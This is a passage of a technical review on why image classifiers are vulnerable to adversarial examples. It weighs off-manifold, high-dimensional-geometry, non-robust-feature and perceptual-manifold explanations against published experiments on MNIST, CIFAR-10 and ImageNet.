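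A weaker but more general result covers curved manifolds. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. For any smooth manifold with positive codimension, we can choose a slope in the normal directions at each point, subject to mild consistency conditions, and there will be a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has exactly those slopes. Adding this function to a network's output changes the gradient in the normal directions but leaves every answer on the manifold unchanged, so even perfect behaviour on natural data does not determine that gradient.

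The theorem does not show that training produces large or harmful slopes. According to the 2026 paper, limited network capacity and training both constrain the normal gradient, and in its experiments this part of the gradient was highly informative.

### Where an unconstrained gradient should point

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) notes that near the decision boundary, the gradient of the loss is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary tilts toward the manifold or lies along it, this perpendicular points away from the manifold. In the tilted example with $t = 0.1$, about 97% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. The share is even larger for an FGSM step, because FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For any positive tilt, it moves all 3,072 coordinates by the same amount, so only 1/3,072 of the step's squared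 length is along the manifold.

The number of dimensions alone makes it likely that most of the gradient points off the manifold. Suppose an image has 20 directions along the manifold and 3,052 off it. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie along the manifold, the typical slope in those 20 directions would have to be about 12 times as steep as in the others. Training tends to make networks respond strongly to the directions in which natural images differ, but it does little to suppress their response to all the others. However, Melamed's theorem sets a minimum only for the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, so the part along the manifold could be even larger.

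Random steps also leave the manifold, so finding that an attack does is weak evidence for any of these accounts. A gradient can point mostly off the manifold and still align with it far more than a random direction would. In the tilted example, the share of the gradient along the manifold is 3.2%, about 100 times the average for random noise.

Adversarial training should bring perturbations closer to the manifold. The 2019 paper conjectures that it removes the tilt towards directions of low variance, so the gradient stays closer to the manifold. Shamir's group expect a similar effect because, in their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. A vertical step to the boundary then becomes longer, and the shortest way across has a larger component along the manifold.

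The account above does not require every adversarial example to lie off the manifold. In 2019, David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too, so Salvatore and colleagues argue that off-manifold geometry cannot be the full explanation.

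## Can adversarial examples be explained without leaving the manifold?

Adversarial examples on the data manifold need an explanation that does not depend on off-manifold directions. Researchers have looked for one in the geometry of high-dimensional data, patterns in natural images, and the size of the regions that networks assign to each class.

### Errors on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided having to approximate the data manifold by choosing one with a simple equation. Each example is a random point at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and the classifier has to predict which. The manifold is therefore two concentric spheres, and a point lies on it if its distance from the origin is exactly 1 or 1.3. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions.

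Their attack follows the gradient as PGD does, but after every step it rescales the point to its original distance from the origin. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its true class cannot change.

The group trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the manifold. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Adversarial examples therefore do not have to lie off the data manifold. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

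The group's theorem explains why rare errors can be close to almost every point. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Whatever the classifier, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$.

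The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which implies that of all regions with the same area on a sphere, a round cap is the farthest from the other points on average. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so a cap around the pole has to reach nearly to the equator to cover even 1% of it. Most points are therefore close to the cap, and if the errors cover the same area in any other shape, they are even closer on average.

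Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed. One design has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, with one coefficient per dimension, and it classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside that range, but it made no test errors because the mistakes in separate dimensions cancel out for a typical point. With unlimited training data, the same design learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples.

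Gilmer and colleagues infer that detection is hopeless on this dataset, because almost any error is close to a correctly classified point and nothing marks it as the result of tampering. A detector that measures distance from the manifold would certainly fail, since that distance is zero for both errors and correctly classified points.

Each sphere has 499 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of 1, whereas a class of natural images in CIFAR-10 has about 20 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of more than 3,000. On a sphere in 20 dimensions with an error rate of 1%, the formula puts the nearest error about 0.5 away, or half the radius.

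In its own test on MNIST, the group constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The error rate alone therefore does not explain why the network's errors on MNIST are so close.

### Theorems about every classifier

Gilmer's theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed this condition. They assume that each class is spread through the cube of all possible images, with a probability density that never exceeds some number $U$. Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to a class. With probability at least

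$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

a random image of that class is either misclassified already or within an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of an image that gets a different answer. This is the formula as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give it, with a typographical error in the original corrected.

If a class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of its images. That distance is short compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55 units long. The theorem is much weaker for the $L_\infty$ norm. At the usual budget of 8/255, the formula is negative even when $U$ is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also counts every change in the classifier's answer, including those where the true class changes too.

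Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a bound for attacks that stay on the manifold. They assume that a smooth generator $g$ turns a list $z$ of $d$ normally distributed random numbers into an image $g(z)$. The manifold is the set of images that the generator can produce, and an on-manifold attack has to end at another of them. Suppose that changing $z$ by some amount never changes the image by more than $L$ times as much, and that no class contains more than half of the images. Then the share of images whose answer changes within an on-manifold distance $\eta$ is at least

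$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} .$$

At $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. If the data are scaled so that a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, the change is small relative to that length when $d$ is large and $L$ is not.

The three researchers compared this bound with real classifiers, using a generator with 100 random inputs. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a change of 10% of an image's typical length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. For a conventionally trained network, 0.59% was enough on the learned manifold and 0.02% without that restriction. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 0.83% and 0.20%. Both networks were thus much less robust than the theorem allows. The conventional network's adversarial examples on the learned manifold were about 30 times as far from the original image as the nearest ones found in ambient space.

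In principle, a defender can remove most of this difference. Suppose a classifier first replaces every input with the closest image the generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance $r$, the replacement is at most $r$ from the altered image, so it is at most $2r$ from the original. The attacker therefore has to move the image at least half as far as an on-manifold attack would. This assumes the defender can always find the closest image.

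### How localised data escape the theorems

These bounds become weak when a class occupies a tiny part of ambient space, because its density there is then very high. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call such data concentrated. The name is confusing because "concentration of measure" already refers to the fact that most points in a high-dimensional space lie near any large set. Malekzadeh Goradel's group therefore call the data localised.

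A class is localised at rate $a$ if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-an}$. Pal and colleagues proved that a classifier can be robust to $L_2$ changes of size $\epsilon$ only if at least one class is localised at rate $\epsilon$. Localisation is not sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same small set. If the sets are also mostly more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class's label to all points within $\epsilon$ of that class's set, and these regions are similar to the tubes that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe.

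The proof shows that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable, but it does not provide a way to train such a classifier.

### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in natural data that predict the class but are easy to reverse. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any number that can be calculated from the image. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse the correlation within the budget:

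$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] < 0 .$$

A modified version of the earlier tilted-boundary example shows how this works. The first coordinate is still $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the other 3,071 coordinates now averages 0.01 in one class and $-0.01$ in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each is almost useless as a predictor on its own, but their sum averages 30.7 or $-30.7$ with a standard deviation of only 5.5, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker can reverse the sum by moving each of these coordinates by 0.02. Unlike in the original example, a classifier trained on this data has good reason to put weight on them.

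To test whether attacks exploit such features, the group altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a conventionally trained network classified it as a chosen target class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that a person would call a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". The group then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

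If the alterations were quirks of the first network, the new network should do no better than chance (10%). Its accuracy was about 63% when the targets were random. In another version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label. Accuracy was still about 44%.

Shamir and colleagues explain this result with the dimpled manifold model instead. By construction, the first network gives every altered image its new label, so its decision boundary already fits the relabelled dataset. That boundary also separates natural images correctly. If training leads the new network to a similar boundary, it will classify natural images correctly too, even if the alterations contain nothing typical of the target class.

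This explanation works only if the new network learns a similar boundary, which is not guaranteed. Suppose a linear classifier in the original tilted example is trained on attacked points with reversed labels. The old boundary would fit them perfectly, but standard training favours the boundary with the widest margin, which misclassifies every natural example. The dimpled manifold account therefore needs a reason why deep networks would learn the old boundary instead. Non-robust features provide one, because the same patterns help classify both the altered images and the natural ones.

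Both mechanisms may operate. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

An attack on non-robust features can still leave the manifold. In the adapted example, the attacked point has a first coordinate typical of one class and a sum typical of the other. Each value looks natural on its own, but the combination almost never occurs in the data.

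### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look at everything a network would accept as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as

$$\text{PM}_c = \left\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\}.$$

A perceptual manifold depends on the network, unlike the data manifold, which is a property of natural images. The perceptual manifold for "cat" can include static that no person would call a cat. A confident adversarial example always lies on the perceptual manifold of the wrong class, whether or not it lies on the data manifold.

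To sample a perceptual manifold, the researchers started from random static and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and calculated the participation ratio of the results. For CLIP, they required a high similarity to a text prompt instead.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold | Participation ratio, natural images of a class |
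|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-sized images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Conventional ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Salvatore's group call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network would accept exponentially many images that a person would reject. With CLIP, a prompt of random letters gave about the same participation ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

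Their explanation of adversarial examples is that such a large region comes close to every point in ambient space, including images of other classes. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond $R$ counts.

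The group drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which gives $R \approx 19.3$. For $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. At $d = 250$ it is still about 470. At $d = 3{,}072$ the formula gives about 11, while the group's simulation gave about 50. The formula is too low there because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

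A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest $L_2$ change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. In the ellipsoid model, distance falls with dimension, but the wrong class is still too far away for an attack within that budget to reach. For real networks with the highest participation ratios, the measured squared distance fell towards zero.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios and perceptual manifolds farther from both random static and natural images. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, showed both trends too. In one of the more robust CIFAR-10 networks (71% robust accuracy), the ratio fell to 80 for deer, and some of the samples were recognisable as deer. Samples from conventional networks looked like static.

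This correlation does not prove that a smaller perceptual manifold makes a network robust. None of the networks had been trained to shrink the manifold, and adversarial training could separately shrink it and increase robustness. One network in the study reached 43% robust accuracy with participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,016, so a network can be substantially robust without its manifold shrinking much.

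The group's sampling method also partly links the measurements, because a short distance to the perceptual manifold almost automatically produces a high participation ratio. If a network accepts an image after a tiny change to static, the sample is still nearly static and has nearly the same ratio as static. With $N$ samples, pure static has an expected ratio of about $D/(1+D/N)$. For a million samples this is 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the conventional network.

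The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison. Conventional networks are often at least 95% confident in their correct answers, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The search therefore has to push a robust network well beyond its usual confidence, which may lengthen the path and lower the ratio.

The participation ratio also differs from the region's dimension in the strict sense. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any image it accepts with more than 0.9 confidence is surrounded by a small ball of images it also accepts. Every perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. A ratio of 250 means that the samples vary mostly in a few hundred directions, which helps describe the region's shape but does not determine its volume.

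### What measurements on images support

Malekzadeh Goradel's group tested whether real image classes are spread out enough for the inevitability theorems to apply. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the model that made them. They fitted a box around all the images in each class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the class varies most, and calculated the rate $\lambda$ for which the box's volume equals $e^{-\lambda n}$.

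The average rate for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and the other collections showed the same trend. At the higher resolution, the volume is around $e^{-80{,}000}$. The density is then so high that the lower bound from Shafahi's group falls below zero. The exact rates are rough because the calculation required adding many altered copies of each image, but the bound is below zero by an enormous margin.

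These theorems therefore do not explain why image classifiers are vulnerable. The measurements also do not show that a robust classifier exists, because the researchers could not measure whether the classes are far enough apart.

Networks nevertheless became easier to fool as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust network at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. The total $L_2$ length of the change still rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because there were 39 times as many pixels.

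Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing each pixel of a digit image with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels raises the greatest $L_2$ robustness any classifier can achieve by exactly the factor $b$. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side would raise it by a factor of 6.25. Real photographs also gain detail at higher resolution, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the networks fell well short of the robustness possible at the higher resolution. In the group's experiments on enlarged digits, adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling while conventionally trained ones became easier to fool, a difference the group attributed to the training process.

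Attackers needed relatively little extra change to the input to produce a wrong answer chosen in advance. At the highest resolution, targeted attacks needed between 2.3 and 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, averaged over the target classes.

The resolution results fit more than one theory. Higher resolution adds off-manifold directions, as the codimension explanations require, but it also adds pixels that can carry weak predictive patterns. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated images, whose labels depend on faint traces left by the model that made them. Non-robust features would be expected to produce this result, but the study did not test for them.

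Among explanations that do not require adversarial examples to leave the data manifold, non-robust features have the most direct support so far. The relabelling experiment tested the effect of changing a network's training data, whereas the evidence for perceptual manifolds comes from comparing existing networks. However, the experiment shows only that attacks carry information about natural classes, and it does not measure how far the attacked images are from the manifold.

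*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) explains why theorems about nearby errors cannot settle that question. For each point on the data manifold, Huang defines an escape energy, the smallest perturbation that takes the point to the decision boundary along a permitted path. The share of the data with an escape energy below the perturbation budget measures how vulnerable the classifier is. Whether a particular attack can find such a path is a separate matter that depends on the information available to it along the way. The framework is mathematical and does not test the rival explanations. But even when two attacks on the same classifier have the same permitted paths, and therefore the same escape energies, they can take different routes and end at different distances from the manifold.

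## Do gradient-based attacks on image classifiers leave the manifold?

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural images, so some researchers write a program that draws artificial images and whose settings define the manifold exactly. Others approximate the manifold of a real dataset, often with a generative model. This is a network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into images like those in the dataset.

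Researchers can measure an attack's distance from the manifold exactly on artificial images, but these are much simpler than photographs. For real images they have to approximate the manifold, and the approximation misses fine detail, so some of the measured distance is approximation error. A generative model used for this can also produce smudged images that would never occur in the data, and an attack that ends at one of these is wrongly counted as on-manifold.

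Random noise also leaves the manifold, so a study has to compare an attack with noise, or with the same attack confined to randomly chosen directions, to show that the attack favours off-manifold directions.

### Letters with a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built an artificial dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the whole 28 by 28 image, so the manifold has six intrinsic dimensions in an ambient space of 784. They also used real images from EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity photographs, which the classifier had to sort into male and female).

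Their main attack was PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. They attacked 1,000 test images from five random starts each and stopped a run as soon as the classifier's answer changed. For every adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ on FONTS, they then adjusted the six numbers to find the closest image on the manifold, $\pi(\tilde{x})$, and measured the distance

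$$\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 .$$

The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle.

For EMNIST, the researchers approximated the manifold around each test image with a flat subspace that passed through the image and ran in the directions of the 50 images most similar to the adversarial example. The perturbations were again almost perpendicular to the manifold, and Carlini and Wagner's attack also left it. The researchers note that a defender could not use this measurement to detect attacks, because it requires the original image.

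Random noise would have given almost the same distances. With 6 tangent directions out of 784, the distance from a noisy FONTS image to the manifold is about 99.6% of the noise's length, and with 50 directions it is about 97%. Distance is also an insensitive measure of the angle between a perturbation and the manifold. If a quarter of the perturbation's squared length ran along the manifold, the distance would still be 87% of its length. The measurements therefore show that PGD leaves the manifold, but not that it does so more directly than noise.

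Stutz's group also gives a theoretical reason to expect perturbations at right angles to the manifold. If the expected loss is constant on the manifold around an image, its slope is zero in every tangent direction, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero, and therefore almost constant, on natural images.

An almost constant loss is not enough, however. With two classes, the usual loss is $L = \log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Its gradient is

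$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla m .$$

When a classifier is confident, its large margin $m$ shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. If the margin varies along the manifold, much of the gradient can be tangent to it even where the loss is tiny. An $L_\infty$ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient does not weaken it. How much of the gradient lies along the manifold therefore has to be measured.

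### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An attacker can stay on the manifold by changing an image's latent code instead of its pixels. Stutz's group used an encoder to find the code $z$ of an image, then looked for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that would make the classifier $f$ misclassify the decoded image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big).$$

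The decoder is differentiable, so this attack is still gradient-based and can use PGD. On FONTS, the decoder is the program that draws the letters. For the real datasets, the researchers trained a separate generative model for each class, with codes of ten numbers. They set $\eta$ to 0.3 and attacked 2,500 test images.

The group uses separate models to keep the true class the same. They count an adversarial example as on-manifold only if the original class remains the most probable one for the altered image, given the data distribution. When they trained a single model on all the classes, some attacks turned one character into another, even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1.

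The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets, although they were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The pixel changes were also larger and easier to interpret. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another the collar of a pullover. The CelebA results are less convincing because the generative models reproduced faces poorly, and most of the adversarial examples did not look realistic.

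Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, natural images that could have appeared in a test set and that the classifier gets wrong. To test this, they trained five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate.

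The success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed with the test error, and against fully connected networks it stayed close to 100%. More data therefore corrected errors on the manifold but had almost no effect on those off it. The on-manifold success rate can still be much higher than the test error, as with the concentric spheres, because an attack searches for errors that a test set may not happen to sample.

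If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, but it returned when the group replaced the generative model with worst-case shifts, rotations and similar transformations. Adversarial training on ordinary PGD examples lowered accuracy, and it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match normal training. The group attribute this to the network also having to learn noise-like patterns off the manifold.

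### Which mistakes are excusable?

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed the remaining doubt about whether an on-manifold attack changes the true class. Their images show a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes 100 points on the curve from a latent code, checks geometrically for a crossing and draws a 60 by 60 pixel image. The program can recompute the correct label after any change to the latent code.

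They trained a standard image network, ResNet-34, on 66 million of these images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. The same architecture trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35%, so the task is not trivial. They then attacked the well-trained network in latent space with nine budgets, the most effective of which reduced its accuracy to 94.8%. Larger changes to the latent code were less effective because they often changed the true answer or made the curve easier to classify.

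In pixel space, PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86% with perturbations that are very hard to see. The error rate was about 1% without an attack, 5% under the best on-manifold attack, and 87% under the pixel attack. Latent and pixel budgets have no common scale, but no latent budget raised the error rate nearly as much as the pixel attack did.

Kindermans and Staats also measured each image's difficulty by estimating how far its code had to move before the true answer changed. The true answer changed within the smallest distance tested for only 6% of ordinary images, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without an attack. The errors from the latent attack also tended to be closer to the true boundary than ordinary images. Under the pixel attack, the network failed on easy and difficult images alike. These results support the view that on-manifold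 adversarial examples are generalisation errors, in a setting where the true labels are certain.

If leaving the manifold causes most errors, training a network on the surrounding region should prevent them. Kindermans and Staats added random pixel noise to the training images, with a typical $L_2$ length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack's budget. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. On images of 120 by 120 pixels, noise training gave 88.52% accuracy against an attack of comparable strength per pixel. Kindermans and Staats doubt that the method would keep working in higher dimensions, because the volume of the region around the manifold grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

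The noise result is consistent with the off-manifold explanation but does not rule out others. Training with noise also discourages a network from relying on faint patterns spread over many pixels, and such patterns could exist in natural data as well as off the manifold.

### Forcing an attack on or off the manifold

Shamir and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on the same networks. To estimate the tangent directions, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code of $k$ numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Then, for each test image, they changed each code number slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed, which gave $k$ directions.

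They then ran three versions of PGD under the $L_2$ norm and stopped each at the first wrong answer. One version was unrestricted. The on-manifold version kept only the part of each gradient step along the estimated tangent directions, and the off-manifold version removed that part.

Compared with the unrestricted attack, the off-manifold attack had to move an image only 1% to 3% farther, while the on-manifold attack had to move it 3.6 to 6.2 times as far. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average distance was 0.305 for the off-manifold attack and 1.87 for the on-manifold attack. The researchers take this as support for the dimpled manifold model.

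But the number of directions could produce a similar gap without any dimples. Suppose the classifier's margin $m$ falls linearly as the image changes, with gradient $g$. An attacker confined to a subspace $V$ does best by following $g_V$, the part of the gradient inside it, and needs a step of length $m/\|g_V\|$. If $V$ consists of $k$ random directions out of $n$, then $\|g_V\|$ is about $\sqrt{k/n}\,\|g\|$, so the step has to be longer by a factor of

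$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}} .$$

The table compares this prediction with the measured distances. It also shows the fraction of an unrestricted perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold, calculated from the average length ratios that Shamir's group reports.

| Dataset | $n$ | $k$ | On-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | Prediction for random directions | Share of perturbation along the manifold | Share for random noise |
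|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold attack needed less distance than an attack in random directions should, and ordinary perturbations ran along the manifold more than noise does. Only CIFAR-10 shows a preference for off-manifold directions. That preference is modest, and the step size may have exaggerated it. In the paper's settings, each on-manifold step on CIFAR-10 was 1.2 long, so the average distance of 1.87 is less than two steps. If both attacks overshot the boundary by half a step on average, the true ratio would be about 5.3 instead of 6.2.

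Shamir's group also report that the on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the classifier's scores on the three datasets. For a step along the gradient of a linear function, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The shares in the table are close to these figures, so the figures are not independent evidence.

Shamir's group calculated what to expect from random vectors but did not run PGD in random subspaces. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran that control on different networks in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They confined PGD to randomly chosen pixel values in 10,000 ImageNet images and measured its success against a ResNet-50. Under the $L_2$ norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on $\epsilon\sqrt{k/n}$, as the linear calculation predicts. Shamir's group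 also attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the prediction of 6.5 is reasonable in that case. A direct test would run the attack twice on the same images, once confined to tangent directions and once to the same number of random directions.

How much an attack suffers from having fewer directions also depends on the norm. Under $L_\infty$, Godfrey and colleagues found that success depended on $\epsilon k/n$, without the square root that applies under $L_2$. An attack restricted to a tenth of the pixel values therefore needs ten times the $L_\infty$ budget but only about three times the $L_2$ budget. Attacks can still succeed in small subspaces. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites one that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet by changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000.

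Other results on CIFAR-10 suggest that dimension is only part of the explanation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi found that the on-manifold distance for a conventional network was about 30 times the unrestricted distance. Their generator had 100 inputs, so the calculation for random directions predicts a factor of only 5.5. The network may well have been more sensitive off the manifold than along it. The true factor could also be smaller than 30, because a search through a curved generator may miss the closest on-manifold adversarial example.

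The quality of the manifold approximation limits what these comparisons can establish. In the dimpled manifold experiments, the average $L_2$ distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet, while unrestricted adversarial perturbations had lengths of only about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller reconstruction distances of about 0.55 and 3.9, but these still exceed the perturbation lengths.

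Shamir's group used the autoencoder to estimate directions, not distances, but directions estimated that far from an image may be wrong. Poor estimates would be partly random, which would move the results towards the prediction for random directions. The close match on ImageNet could therefore mean either that the network is about equally sensitive to directions along and off the manifold, or that the autoencoder missed the tangent directions.

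### When on-manifold attacks succeed more often

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks are more successful. They approximated the manifold in two ways. For generative adversarial examples (Gen-AE), they ran PGD on the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz's group did. For eigenspace adversarial examples (Eigen-AE), they ran PGD on the pixels but allowed changes only in the directions in which the training images of a class vary most.

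The table gives the accuracy that remained after ordinary PGD and after PGD on the latent code. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Dataset | Standard network, pixel PGD | Standard network, latent PGD | Adversarially trained network, pixel PGD | Adversarially trained network, latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
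| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against standard networks, the latent attack did better than pixel PGD only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. Its advantage was large only against networks that had been trained to resist pixel PGD, because that training had not prepared them for the latent attack.

The budgets are not comparable either. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1. The group chose the latent budgets by how good the generated images looked, and they note that a small change to the code can move an image a long way in pixel space. The dimpled manifold experiments measured how far each attack had to go, using the same distance measure for both, while the Gen-AE comparison measured how often each attack succeeded within its own budget. An on-manifold attack can need several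 times the distance and still succeed more often if its budget permits that distance.

Eigen-AE allows a fairer comparison, because its high-variance and low-variance attacks have the same $L_2$ budget and the same number of directions. A CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% under PGD restricted to the 500 directions of highest variance, to 22% under PGD restricted to the 500 directions of lowest variance, and to 5.27% under unrestricted PGD. Individual high-variance directions were thus more useful to the attacker than low-variance ones.

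This is compatible with on-manifold attacks having to go farther than unrestricted ones. Suppose that, at a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient is twice as large along each of 20 tangent directions as along each of the 3,052 normal directions. An attacker who may use only 20 directions should choose the tangent ones. But together they account for only 2.6% of the gradient's squared length, so an attack confined to them has to go about 6.3 times as far as an unrestricted attack.

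Eigen-AE is nevertheless a loose approximation of an on-manifold attack. Its 500 directions are 25 times the usual estimate of the intrinsic dimension of a CIFAR-10 class. If the manifold is curved, a direction in which the class varies a lot overall may also point off the manifold at a particular image. Xiao and colleagues did not report results for 500 random directions, which would show whether the high-variance directions are unusually effective or the low-variance ones unusually weak.

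Their theoretical analysis suggests the opposite of the Eigen-AE result. For normally distributed data that lie exactly in a subspace, they prove that an ordinary attack increases the loss infinitely by moving off the subspace. But the loss in this theorem measures how improbable an input is under the data distribution, and any point off the subspace has probability zero. The theorem therefore does not show that a neural network makes more mistakes there.

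### Larger images

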